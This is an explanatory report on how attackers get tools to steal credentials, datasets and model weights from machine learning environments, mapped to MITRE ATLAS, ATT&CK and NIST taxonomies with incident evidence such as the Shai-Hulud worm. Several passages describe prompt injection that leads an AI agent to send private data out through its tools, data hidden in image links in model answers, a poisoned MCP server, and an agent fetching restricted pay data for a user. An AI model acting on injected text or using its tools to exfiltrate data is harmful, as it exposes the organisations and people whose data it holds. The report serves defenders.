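# How attackers obtain tools to take data out of machine learning environments, and what limits them

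## What can be stolen from a machine learning environment, and where do tools come in?

A machine learning environment consists of the computers, storage, software and accounts that an organisation uses to build, train, run and connect AI models. Thieves enter these environments for the same reasons they enter other computer systems: to copy something valuable, or to find a password that gives access to something else. Besides the customer records and login details that any business holds, these environments contain AI artifacts, meaning models, datasets and the files that go with them. The most valuable artifact is often a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone who holds them run the model.

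To steal on any significant scale, an attacker needs software to search the systems and gather what is valuable (collection), and to move it out without permission (exfiltration). Some of this software is malware, written for theft, and some is dual-use tools, which are made for legitimate work such as copying files between servers but can be used equally well for theft.

### One company's systems

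A mid-sized insurer might have data scientists who train a model to flag suspicious claims, and claims handlers who ask an AI assistant about policies. Many firms now have similar systems. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026), based on data from more than 1,200 organisations that use the company's cloud security product, found that 51.5% had adopted AI to build their own applications. Orca sells remedies for the problems it counts, and its customers are not a random sample, so its figures are more reliable on which systems companies run than on how badly they run them.

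Data scientists work in notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and comments and let them run the code piece by piece. In *Becoming the trainer*, Brett Hawkins describes attacks that he and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red carried out on clients' systems at the clients' request. He writes that notebooks can hold plain-text passwords for other services, along with the addresses of the servers those passwords open. Notebooks are meant to be accessible only to the data science team, but anyone who gets into a team member's laptop can open them too.

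The notebook sends heavy computation to a training cluster, a group of machines that the insurer rents from a cloud provider while a job runs. These machines hold a copy of the training code, sometimes the data, and settings that often include credentials for other parts of the environment. Few people log in to the cluster directly, but it fetches and runs code from a shared repository, so anyone who can change that code has a way in.

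The cluster reads from a data store that holds years of claims, photographs, letters and payment records. Training data often sits in one place so that the training process can fetch it efficiently, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that cyber security agencies of several countries issued jointly. Keeping the data together also makes it easier to steal.

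Each training run is recorded in an experiment tracker, which logs parameters, metrics, artifacts and code versions, according to Databricks, a data platform company. The best models then go into a model registry, the central list from which the company puts models into production. At least 30% of the AI adopters in Orca's data had MLflow, an open-source program that serves as both tracker and registry. The registry may not hold the model files themselves, because MLflow can keep them on a local disk or in cloud storage such as Amazon S3, with a tracking server that controls access. A thief could therefore use the registry to find a model and then copy its files from storage. The whole data science team and the automated processes that deploy models usually have access to both.

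The claims handlers' assistant relies on a retrieval database, also called a vector database, which 64% of Orca's AI adopters have. It stores the insurer's documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, so that the assistant can look up relevant text before it answers. Researchers have partly reconstructed original text from embeddings, and Orca Security concludes that a leaked vector database is in effect a leaked document store. Partial reconstruction does not fully support that conclusion, but many of these databases also store the original passages, which an attacker could read directly.

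The insurer's applications reach the companies that supply its language models through an AI gateway, software that routes requests to several providers and holds the keys for them. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, offers one address for more than 100 providers. It logs requests and issues each person or team a virtual key with its own budget and list of permitted models, so employees never need to see the insurer's real provider keys. The drawback is that a single server handles those keys and every prompt and response that passes through it.

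Finally, there are AI agents, models that can take actions by calling software tools. A tool may be a database query, an email function or an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Databricks (2026) contrasts agents with retrieval systems, which only read from a fixed set of documents. An agent repeatedly chooses a tool, checks the result and tries another, and it may reach data that nobody meant the user to see. In Databricks's example, an employee asks how executive pay affects margins. The agent has access to a sales tool and a restricted personnel tool, so it fetches the pay data and summarizes it for the employee. Agents commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts, according to *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates.

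Least privilege is the rule that each person, program or agent gets only the permissions its task requires. The available figures suggest that companies do not follow it very closely. Tenable (2026), another security vendor, found that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that Amazon's AI services can assume, and that 73% of the roles for SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service, were inactive. Inactive roles keep their permissions. Orca reports that 80% of organisations using SageMaker keep all five insecure default settings. The Cloud Security Alliance's list of these settings includes administrator-level access and direct exposure to the internet. Another of the five is the absence of a newer protection for machine credentials, but Orca reports elsewhere that only 47.9% lack it. Both figures can be right only if they count different things.

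### Four targets and their sizes

| Target | Typical size | Where the insurer keeps it | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Bytes to kilobytes | Notebooks, laptops, training machines, AI gateway | Access to whatever they open |
| Prompts and logs | Kilobytes to a few megabytes per request, gigabytes over time | AI gateway, monitoring systems | Customer details, internal plans, secrets that staff pasted in |
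| Datasets | Megabytes to many terabytes | Data store, retrieval database | Private records, costly curated material |
| Model weights | Megabytes for simple models, gigabytes to terabytes for language models | Artifact storage, machines that serve the model | A working copy of the model |

Credentials are short strings of characters, and a thousand of them fit in a file smaller than a photograph. Their value depends on what they give access to and how long they work. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* shows that the share of Amazon cloud users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, so a stolen key may work for years. In Orca's data, between 25% and 40% of the organisations using OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face services kept at least one API key (the password a program uses to call a service) in an unsafe place, where attackers can find it more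 easily.

A model's context window limits the length of a prompt. NVIDIA gives the context window of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as 1,048,576 tokens. A token is roughly four characters of English, so the longest text prompt Kimi K3 can take is about four megabytes. Most prompts are far shorter, but a log of them can grow large. If the insurer's assistant handles a million requests a year at ten kilobytes each, its log grows by ten gigabytes a year.

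Dataset sizes vary the most. The insurer's claims history might take up a few gigabytes or several terabytes, depending mainly on the photographs. At the upper end, Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, quotes Moonshot's figure of about 15 trillion text and image tokens for one stage of that model's training. If all those tokens were text, they would take up about 60 terabytes before compression.

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish file sizes, so open releases are the best guide. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Heavier compression shrinks a model further, usually with some loss of quality. 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* documents two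 builds of a 284-billion-parameter model at about 81 and 91 gigabytes; at the traditional 16 bits per parameter, the same model would need 568 gigabytes. The insurer's own models are probably much smaller. A language model with eight billion parameters, adapted to its paperwork, takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, and a conventional fraud detector may take up only a few megabytes.

Model weights are valuable because they are ready to use. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, points out that weights combine the results of months of engineering, curated data and computing budgets of millions of dollars, and that a competitor can run or adapt them at negligible extra cost. A model's size is a poor guide to its value. Hawkins notes that knowledge of a stolen model helps an attacker craft inputs that evade it, so the insurer's fraud detector, though only a few megabytes,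 could be worth more to a fraud ring than any chatbot.

Research know-how does not fit the table. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights, and a later RAND report extended the scheme to "algorithmic insights", the ideas behind a training method. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across documents, code and people's heads.

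The tool an attacker needs depends largely on how much data they want to take. A person can copy a key by hand. An infostealer, which is malware that automatically gathers saved passwords, session cookies, keys and files from a computer, can send out hundreds of keys in one small message. Stealing a terabyte requires a program that can sustain a long transfer and recover when the connection drops, as well as somewhere to store the data. Large thefts are also easier to limit with egress controls, which restrict where data leaving a network can go, how fast it can leave, or how much can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. That is less than 1% of Kimi K3, but enough to hold every password the insurer has ever issued.

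The target's location matters as much, because it determines where the attacker's software has to run. If the target is on a laptop, some program has to run on that laptop. If it is in cloud storage that accepts connections from the internet, a valid credential is enough, and the software can run on the attacker's own machine. Weights also tend to be stored in several places. *CloakLM* observes that companies serve the same unchanged model files from rented processors and shared data centres in many regions, and each copy is another place to steal from.

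### From obtaining a tool to sending the data out

Before any contact with the victim, the attacker obtains or builds a tool. The next step is delivery, which means getting the tool to a place from which it can reach the data. An attacker may trick an employee into revealing a password and then install the tool by hand, or may use a supply-chain compromise, which means tampering with software, models or tools that the victim gets from others. The attacker then collects the data and exfiltrates it.

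Real intrusions often repeat the later steps. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker gets in through a phishing message, reaches a data scientist's workstation and takes the credentials for the notebook service. A notebook contains the password for the experiment tracker, and the tracker leads to the registry, where the attacker downloads a complete model. The stolen credentials and password amount to a few hundred bytes, but they make the theft of the model possible.

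In another scenario, the attacker does not need to deliver a tool at all. The attacker finds cloud keys that an organisation has exposed in a public code-hosting account. Permission to read the model service and its storage is enough to download the model, which collects and exfiltrates it in one step, without altering anything or installing a program on the victim's machines.

Automation lets attackers work faster and reach more targets with less skill. Hawkins's team maintains a security testing program that lists the models in a registry and downloads a chosen one with all its files, on several commercial platforms. A patient person could do the same by hand after learning how each platform works. The gain is larger when delivery is also automatic. In February 2026 an unknown party published a tampered version of Cline, an AI coding assistant, on npm, a public service from which developers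 download software components. Orca reports that over eight hours the package installed an AI agent on about 4,000 machines whose developers had not requested it. That is roughly eight machines a minute, far faster than an intruder could work by hand, though the figure does not show whether any data was stolen.

Attackers buy, steal or download their tools, according to MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a companion catalogue that covers attacks on computer systems generally. The seller may be a technology company, a criminal marketplace or another attacker. This usually happens outside the victim's systems, so the victim has no record of it and no way to stop it. MITRE therefore describes preventive controls as difficult at this stage and suggests that detection focus on what happens after a break-in. Some commercial tools, however, carry watermarks that let investigators connect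 a later attack to a particular copy. Sometimes attackers don't need to obtain a tool at all, because the victim has already installed a program they can use.

### Three routes out

Copying files over a network is the oldest way to take data out and the only practical way to take a large model's complete weights. The attacker needs access to the files, a program to send them and a destination. The traffic passes through equipment that the victim or its cloud provider controls, where someone may notice or stop it.

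Attackers can also use prompt injection to make an AI agent send the data out. They place text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a web page, and the text changes what the agent does. Databricks describes this as dangerous when all three of these conditions hold: the agent can see private information, it reads material from outside, and it can act, for example by sending messages. Removing any one of them reduces the risk. The attacker may not need a program inside the company, because the agent's own tools collect and send the data under permissions the company granted. In network monitoring, this can look like the agent's normal work, so a record of which tools the agent called, and why, is better evidence.

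The third possibility is to infer the data from a model's answers, without accessing the files. NCSC New Zealand's guidance distinguishes three ways to do this: model inversion, which yields general insight into the training data; membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in it; and training data extraction, which recovers content. An attacker can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The new model imitates the original but does not contain its weights. All of these attacks need only an account and a program that sends many questions, and the data leaves in the same form as legitimate answers. If the insurer offered its assistant to customers, it could limit how many questions each account asks, but it could not block this route completely without shutting down the service.

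## How do threat taxonomies describe getting and using these tools?

Security teams compare attacks using taxonomies, which are catalogues that give each kind of attacker behaviour a name and a number. If two companies report technique T0037, both mean that an intruder searched a computer's own files for sensitive data. MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, maintains the two catalogues most relevant here. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems.

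### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, such as collection or exfiltration. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defensive measure, linked to the techniques it works against. A case study breaks one attack into steps and assigns a technique to each. Release 2026.07 lists 16 tactics, 37 mitigations, and case studies numbered 0 to 67 (MITRE, 2026).

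Each technique also has one of three maturity labels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an authorised test or demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. MITRE has added a filter for these labels, so defenders can start with the techniques attackers have already used.

A broad technique's label may apply to only some of its sub-techniques. Exfiltration via AI Inference API, which covers drawing private information out of a model by querying it, is labeled Realized. But of its three sub-techniques, only model extraction (copying a model's abilities through its answers) has that label. Membership inference and model inversion, the two that expose training data, are only Feasible. The insurer from the previous section might conclude from the broad label that criminals already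 recover customer records from fraud models this way, but the catalogue does not support that conclusion.

### Preparing the tools

MITRE places preparation under a tactic called Resource Development, which includes three techniques for tools.

Obtain Capabilities covers software that already exists. Its first sub-technique covers published code for attacking AI models, including libraries that researchers wrote to test how robust a model is. The second, Software Tools, covers ordinary programs that an attacker repurposes. The third covers generative AI. An attacker may use a commercial service, an open model on their own machines, a model with its safety training removed, or one that its makers advertise for crime.

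Develop Capabilities covers tools that attackers build themselves, and one of MITRE's examples is a notebook with hidden exfiltration code. It overlaps with Obtain Capabilities, since MITRE allows for an attacker who obtains a program and then customises it. Next, in Stage Capabilities, attackers put the tool where they will need it for the attack, such as on a rented server, the code-hosting site GitHub or the model repository Hugging Face. They can also stage a poisoned dataset or the text of a prompt injection.

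An infostealer rented from a criminal group doesn't exactly fit any of the three Obtain Capabilities sub-techniques in ATLAS, because it is neither specific to AI nor made for legitimate work. ATT&CK handles this case better because it separates Malware (T1588.001) from Tool (T1588.002), which covers software its makers did not intend for attacks. An analyst using only ATLAS would have to choose the broad technique or apply the Software Tools sub-technique loosely.

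The table gives the techniques that matter most for data theft. ATLAS numbers begin with "AML.", which the table leaves out.

| ATLAS technique | What the attacker does | Maturity | Link to ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparation** | | | |
| Obtain Capabilities (T0016) | Gets existing software | Realized | T1588 |
| Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (T0016.000) | Gets published code for attacking models | Realized | None |
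| Software Tools (T0016.001) | Gets general-purpose programs | Realized | T1588.002 |
| Generative AI (T0016.002) | Gets an AI model or service to help | Realized | None |
| Develop Capabilities (T0017) | Builds a tool | Realized | T1587 |
| Stage Capabilities (T0079) | Puts a tool in place for use | Realized | None |
| **Collection** | | | |
| AI Artifact Collection (T0035) | Gathers models, datasets and records of model use | Realized | None |
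| Data from Information Repositories (T0036) | Searches shared document stores and databases | Realized | T1213 |
| Data from Local System (T0037) | Searches files on a computer | Realized | T1005 |
| Data from AI Services (T0085) | Gets an AI service to retrieve data | Demonstrated | None |
| **Exfiltration** | | | |
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API (T0024) | Draws information out through a model's answers | Realized | None |
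| Exfiltration via Cyber Means (T0025) | Sends data out by conventional methods | Realized | The whole Exfiltration tactic |
| LLM Response Rendering (T0077) | Hides data in an answer that the user's software displays | Demonstrated | None |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | Sends data out through an agent's tools | Realized | None |

The collection techniques differ mainly in where the data is. At the insurer, T0035 would apply to a fraud model in artifact storage, T0036 to internal policies on a SharePoint site, and T0037 to a key on a data scientist's laptop. T0085 would apply if an intruder asked the claims assistant for documents, including ones they could not open directly.

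In LLM Response Rendering, the attacker gets a model to include an image link in its answer, with private data hidden in the image's address. The user's software fetches the image automatically, and the request sends the data to the attacker's server. Researchers have shown this on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but the technique is still rated only Demonstrated.

Attackers have sent data out through agent tools (T0086), but ATLAS lists collecting data from AI services (T0085) as only Demonstrated. One ATLAS incident may explain the difference. Someone published a poisoned MCP server for the email service Postmark, and it secretly copied the attacker on every message it sent. The data was already passing through the server, so the attacker didn't need to collect any from an AI service.

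### Where ATLAS relies on ATT&CK

Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics link to an ATT&CK tactic. The exceptions, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, concern the model itself. Techniques are linked less consistently. For example, the ATLAS technique Stage Capabilities has no link, although ATT&CK has a technique with the same name.

ATLAS relies heavily on ATT&CK to describe ordinary data theft. Its technique Exfiltration via Cyber Means covers every conventional way of sending a file out of a network, but MITRE's description of it is two sentences long, and the second refers readers to ATT&CK. A defender needs ATT&CK to distinguish an upload to cloud storage from a transfer over the attacker's own control channel.

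ATT&CK is also much larger than ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April list 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for business systems alone, as well as 821 pieces of software. A defender who finds a program on a server can look it up in ATT&CK to see which groups have used it and what for. ATLAS has no equivalent list of named tools.

ATT&CK has techniques for automated collection and automated exfiltration, but ATLAS has neither. Automated Collection (T1119) covers an intruder who uses a script or similar method to find and copy data that meets set criteria, such as file type or location. Automated Exfiltration (T1020) covers the use of automated processing to send out the gathered data. ATLAS sorts collection by the kind or location of the data, so an analyst who wants to record that collection was automated has to add the ATT&CK number.

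In December 2022, an unknown attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. On affected machines, the package gathered system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, then sent them out. ATLAS records the collection as Data from Local System and the sending as Exfiltration via Cyber Means. The same two entries would describe an intruder who copied files manually, one by one, so they don't show whether the theft was automated. This difference matters to defenders because a person may take hours and make mistakes, while a program may finish before anyone reads an alert.

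ATLAS links two techniques to the same ATT&CK number, T1211: exploiting a software flaw to steal credentials, and exploiting one to get past defences. In ATT&CK the number belongs to the second, so software that matched entries by number alone would misfile some credential thefts. The catalogues also change on different schedules. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic this spring, but the July release of ATLAS still has it as a single tactic. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the current version of ATT&CK adds techniques that target or use AI, so the split in coverage between the two catalogues is shifting.

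### One mapping in full: the Colab notebook

Google Colab runs notebooks on Google's computers. Users share notebooks by link, and a notebook can ask for access to the user's Google Drive, often for good reasons such as reading training data. In July 2022 Tony Piazza showed how a malicious notebook could abuse that access. MITRE maps the attack in eight steps and classes the case as an exercise, so it is evidence that the attack can work, not that criminals have used it.

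| Step | What happens | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker writes a notebook with hidden malicious code | Develop Capabilities (T0017) |
| 2 | The user finds the notebook online or receives a link | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (T0010.001) |
| 3 | The user lets the notebook connect to Google Drive | Valid Accounts (T0012) |
| 4 | The user runs the code | User Execution (T0011) |
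| 5 | The code searches the Drive for saved models | AI Artifact Collection (T0035) |
| 6 | A server program makes the Drive reachable from the internet | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (T0025) |
| 7 | The owner loses valuable models | AI Intellectual Property Theft (T0048.004) |
| 8 | The owner suffers other harm, for example from the loss of private photos and contacts | External Harms (T0048) |

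The mapping shows that step 3 is the weak point. Google displays a warning there and advises the user to review the code before agreeing. A user who agrees anyway lets the notebook create files in the Drive, edit or delete any file there, and view photos and contacts. If the notebook had received access to only a single folder, the later steps would have yielded much less.

Some of the labels fit poorly. Valid Accounts mainly covers attackers who obtain someone's credentials, but here the user approved a request. Step 5 covers only the search for models, although step 8 includes photos and contacts among the losses. The ATLAS label also doesn't capture that the search was automatic, which ATT&CK's Automated Collection would.

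The attack used two tools, a notebook that the attacker wrote and an existing server program that the notebook downloaded and installed. The largest gap in the mapping is that it includes a step for developing the notebook but none for obtaining the server program, even though Software Tools describes it well. Anyone who counted techniques across case studies would conclude that this attacker relied only on software they had written. The mapping of the PyTorch incident has no preparation step. It begins when the package appears on PyPI, although somebody must have written or acquired the program first.

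A security team can also use mappings to test its defences, by repeating the steps on its own systems and checking which steps it detects. MITRE (2026) has begun preparing guidance and supporting code for such tests, and its first scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots.

### Why the victim can rarely prevent acquisition

Many accounts omit preparation because it usually happens outside the victim's systems, where the victim cannot see or stop it. A program's distributor is better placed to do both, but an attacker's download looks the same as those of thousands of administrators who need the program for their work.

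In MITRE ATLAS, several of a company's usual measures, including user training, access control on production models and the logging of AI activity, are not linked to Obtain Capabilities. MITRE links two mitigations, guardrails and alignment, to its generative AI sub-technique. Guardrails filter a model's inputs and outputs, and alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Whoever develops or runs the model that the attacker wants to use controls both, and that is usually not the victim. Both are also limited because, as MITRE notes, attackers can run open models themselves and people share versions without safeguards.

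Outsiders have a better chance of detecting a tool once an attacker stages it. The operator of a public registry can examine a malicious model or package that an attacker uploads. MITRE links scanning before publication to the technique for publishing poisoned AI artifacts. An attacker who uses a private server avoids that check.

### A taxonomy without tools

MITRE follows an attacker through the stages of an intrusion. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also known as AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that classify or predict, the goals are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results or compromise privacy. For generative models, NIST adds a fourth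 goal, getting around the restrictions on what a model may be used for.

ATLAS uses "capabilities" to mean software and other resources that an attacker can obtain, build or stage, while NIST's taxonomy uses it to mean what the attacker can control or reach, such as part of the training data or the ability to send queries. Someone who can query the insurer's fraud model has a capability in NIST's sense, even without having obtained any tool.

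NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning, so it is of little use for a case like the Colab notebook, which falls largely outside it because the attacker copies files and never attacks a model. It is much more useful for data that leaks through a model's answers. It separates membership inference, reconstruction of training data, inference of a dataset's general properties, and model extraction, and it distinguishes attackers who know the model's internals from those who see only its outputs. Those distinctions matter to anyone deciding what a public model may return. ATLAS and ATT&CK are better for working out how a program reached a storage server.

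### What a catalogue cannot show about frequency

None of these taxonomies measures how often attacks happen. One confirmed incident is enough for the label Realized, and further incidents don't change it. Exfiltration through agent tools and model extraction therefore both have this label, although the incidents behind them differ greatly in scale. The poisoned Postmark server had passed 1,000 downloads a week when it turned malicious. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to its Claude models.

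MITRE's case studies aren't a representative sample of attacks either. Of the 20 added between February and July 2026, 17 are exercises and three are incidents. This ratio isn't a measure of how often researchers and criminals attack AI systems, because researchers publish their work for credit, while thieves hide theirs and victims often have reasons to keep quiet. The label "incident" also doesn't always indicate a crime. MITRE applies it to a 2020 case in which researchers from the security firm spiderSilk got into a private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and found production credentials and keys to cloud storage.

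Changes to the catalogue also make trends hard to read. ATLAS used to have separate techniques for publishing poisoned datasets and publishing poisoned models. The July release made them sub-techniques of a new technique and dropped their old numbers. Anyone tracking cases by technique number would see two techniques disappear and another appear, even if attackers had changed nothing. Estimating how common a technique is would require investigating a known group of organisations over a fixed period and counting both those that attackers had stolen from and those they had not.

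## Which ready-made tools do attackers use?

Companies that investigate break-ins come closer than the taxonomies to showing how often attackers use each tool, because they record which programs the intruders ran in each case. Their clients aren't a random sample of victims, and their cases involve all sorts of systems, not just machine learning environments. But the companies agree that intruders mostly take data with software made for legitimate purposes.

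Much of this evidence comes from ransomware attacks. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a gang can demand money to unlock them, and many gangs now copy the files first and threaten to publish them. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed or suspected data theft in about 77% of the ransomware cases that Google's Mandiant investigators handled in 2025, up from about 57% in 2024. According to Broadcom's *Ransomware 2026* (2026), most of the tools used in such attacks are legitimate, and malware may appear only at the end, when the gang encrypts the files.

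### Legitimate software put to another use

Rclone is a free program that copies files between a computer and cloud storage services such as Google Drive or Amazon S3. It suits both administrators and thieves because it can move a large collection of files to almost any provider without supervision. MITRE ATT&CK's *Rclone* (2022) classifies it as a tool, not malware, and links it to several ransomware campaigns.

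Broadcom describes a typical case from May 2025. Intruders at a financial company scanned the network, copied credentials and ran Rclone, and investigators saw repeated connections to Mega, a file-hosting service. The intruders were inactive for just over a week, then returned and encrypted the files. In one of Mandiant's cases, the intruders used Rclone to send every file of certain common types to a OneDrive account they controlled. This would count as automated collection under ATT&CK, although many companies install Rclone themselves.

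Symantec, which belongs to Broadcom, gives its own figure for Rclone in Symantec's *Ransomware*, and ReliaQuest, another security company, has an older one.

| Investigators | Period | Cases counted | Share with Rclone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadayappan and colleagues | 2025 | Ransomware cases with confirmed or suspected data theft | About 28% |
| Symantec | 2024–2025 | All attacks investigated | 10% |
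| ReliaQuest | September 2023 – July 2024 | Data theft incidents | 57% |

Each firm counts its own clients, and Symantec's base includes attacks in which nobody stole data, so these numbers don't establish a decline in Rclone use. On a similar base, Mandiant's figure is about 22% of ransomware cases, still twice Symantec's. Rclone is clearly common, but in both newer datasets most intruders either used something else or left no trace of Rclone.

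Some attackers used FTP clients, ordinary programs for moving files to and from a server. These appeared in 26% of Mandiant's theft cases. Others used backup and storage programs, including restic and s5cmd, according to Huntress' *Data Exfiltration and Threat Actor Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). Attackers also still use Rclone. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) describes intruders who used it to prepare data for theft before they encrypted a company's systems.

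The programs that matter most to a machine learning team are probably the cloud providers' own command-line clients. Cisco Talos' *Everyday tools, extraordinary crimes* lists the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clients among 16 legitimate programs that thieves can abuse. Mandiant saw intruders in several cases use AzCopy, a Microsoft client, to move stolen files into their own Azure storage. A data scientist's laptop may already have the right client, so an intruder might be able to copy a model from cloud storage without bringing a tool. The case counts don't establish that this happens often, and the stolen data that Sadayappan and colleagues list are legal, personnel, accounting and business development files.

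Finding one of these programs on a computer is weak evidence of theft by itself. Cisco Talos notes that an upload to a thief's storage account can look like a routine backup, since both may go to the same cloud provider over similar encrypted connections. The owner of the receiving account is a better clue.

Defenders have little time to work this out. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Data theft typically happened about three days into the attack and less than two hours before anyone detected the intruder. Over four-fifths of the cases involved organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so the pattern may differ at large AI developers.

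Security products may flag well-known programs that attackers use. Symantec's *Trigona Affiliates Deploy Custom Exfiltration Tool to Streamline Data Theft* (2026) suggests this may be why affiliates of the Trigona ransomware group switched to a custom exfiltration tool in March 2026. Symantec still considers custom malware relatively rare in the stages of an attack before encryption.

### A secret scanner inside a worm

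Developers often leave passwords and keys in code by accident. TruffleHog is an open-source scanner that finds them so that the owner can replace them. It can also test whether a credential still works by making a harmless request to the service that issued it. Leon, writing for the program's maker in *TruffleHog in Your Logs?*, says that the test covers more than 800 kinds of credential and that thousands of security teams run the scanner every day. The same functions are useful to a thief, who also needs to find keys and learn which ones work.

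Leon names three attacks within about a month in 2025 in which intruders used public tools, including TruffleHog, to find credentials. One was a theft from Salesforce customers through a connected service called Drift. Another involved tampered versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The third was Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that moved through npm.

The infection began when a developer installed a poisoned package. A script in the package downloaded TruffleHog, searched the machine for tokens and cloud credentials, and checked which were valid, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages*. It then added an automated job to the victim's GitHub repositories and sent what it had found to an address the attacker had set up. If the victim maintained npm packages, the worm also published infected versions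 of those, which spread it to whoever installed them. By 23 September the worm had compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cyber security agency CISA.

Accounts of how the Shai-Hulud worm started differ. Trend Micro traces it to a phishing email that imitated an npm security alert. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud Ongoing Package Supply Chain Compromise Delivering Data-Stealing Malware* ties it to tokens from the earlier Nx attack. The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise* reports that GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September and traced it to one maintainer's compromised account. That finding would fit either explanation.

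The attacker sent the stolen data to a free service that accepted only 100 requests and soon shut the address down, according to *Shai-Hulud* (ramimac, 2025). The secrets were still exposed, however, because they remained visible in GitHub's job logs. CISA advised organisations to block connections to the collection service and to remove GitHub apps they didn't need.

A second wave began on 24 November 2025. This time the worm copied the data it collected into public GitHub repositories, and Wiz gathered more than 30,000 of these repositories for *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025). Developers' own machines accounted for 23% of the infections. Most of the rest were on servers that build and test software automatically, which may be unmonitored and can hold powerful credentials.

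TruffleHog's output contained up to 400,000 different secrets, but far fewer were usable. The scanner had verified only about 2.5% of them, or some 10,000, and more than half of those were tokens that expire quickly. GitGuardian analysed the same wave and found 2,463 valid secrets in the ten most common categories. It said these made up about two-thirds of its total, which implies roughly 3,700 in all. The two counts are reasonably close if GitGuardian left out most of the short-lived tokens. The worm also contained code for emptying victims' cloud password vaults, but Wiz found that this code never produced any data, apparently because of a bug.

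Entro Security's *Shai Hulud 2.0* reports that AI and agent credentials, including keys for OpenAI and Claude, made up only 0.2% of the exposed secrets. But one of the infected packages, from the automation company Zapier, connects AI agents to MCP services, so anyone who installed it was more likely than most developers to have such keys on their machine.

AI keys also stayed valid longer than some other credentials. By 28 December, more than 95% of the stolen GitHub tokens and more than 90% of the npm tokens no longer worked, according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*. About half of the cloud credentials still worked, as did more than 200 OpenAI and Gemini keys. One likely reason is that GitHub and npm were at the centre of the incident and could cancel their own tokens, while the owners of AI keys had to notice the leak themselves.

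npm removed the malicious packages within hours, but 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data continued to appear each day for a month. Wiz traced over 90% of these late infections to a poisoned extension for code editors. The extension's registry had withdrawn it, but installed copies remained because there was no newer version to replace them. On 24 December the extension's maintainers published a clean version with a higher number, editors updated automatically, and the daily count fell to a handful.

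Attackers can use stolen credentials long after the malware that took them is gone. The worm had taken GitHub and Chrome Web Store credentials from Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency company. In December, thieves stole about $7 million from users through a malicious update to the company's browser extension. The company said with high confidence that the theft was probably related to the worm.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Shai-Hulud* (2026) reasonably classes the worm as malware, since it was written to steal. But the worm used a legitimate scanner for much of its searching, and a count of malware alone would leave that scanner out.

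### Infostealers for rent

Infostealers collect session cookies, among other data. These small files keep a user logged in to a website, and a thief who copies one may be able to enter the account without a password or a second login step.

Infostealer developers write and maintain the malware and rent it out, usually with a control panel where customers can see what it has collected. The customers spread it, often through fake downloads, or pay someone else to do so. Each infected machine yields a bundle of records that criminals call a log. The customer may use the log or sell it to buyers, who can search many logs for one company's name. Police have disrupted several of these services without ending the trade.

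As a result, a buyer who wants models may never handle the malware that infected a data scientist's laptop, which may have been spread by someone with no interest in models. Broadcom finds that ransomware gangs generally get their first credentials from brokers who specialise in breaking into networks and selling access.

Investigators can rarely trace a password back through this chain. In 42% of Sophos's cases, they knew only that the root cause was a compromised credential. Sadayappan and colleagues found stolen credentials in 21% of the ransomware cases with an identified point of entry, and note that the original theft may have happened weeks earlier or on a personal device.

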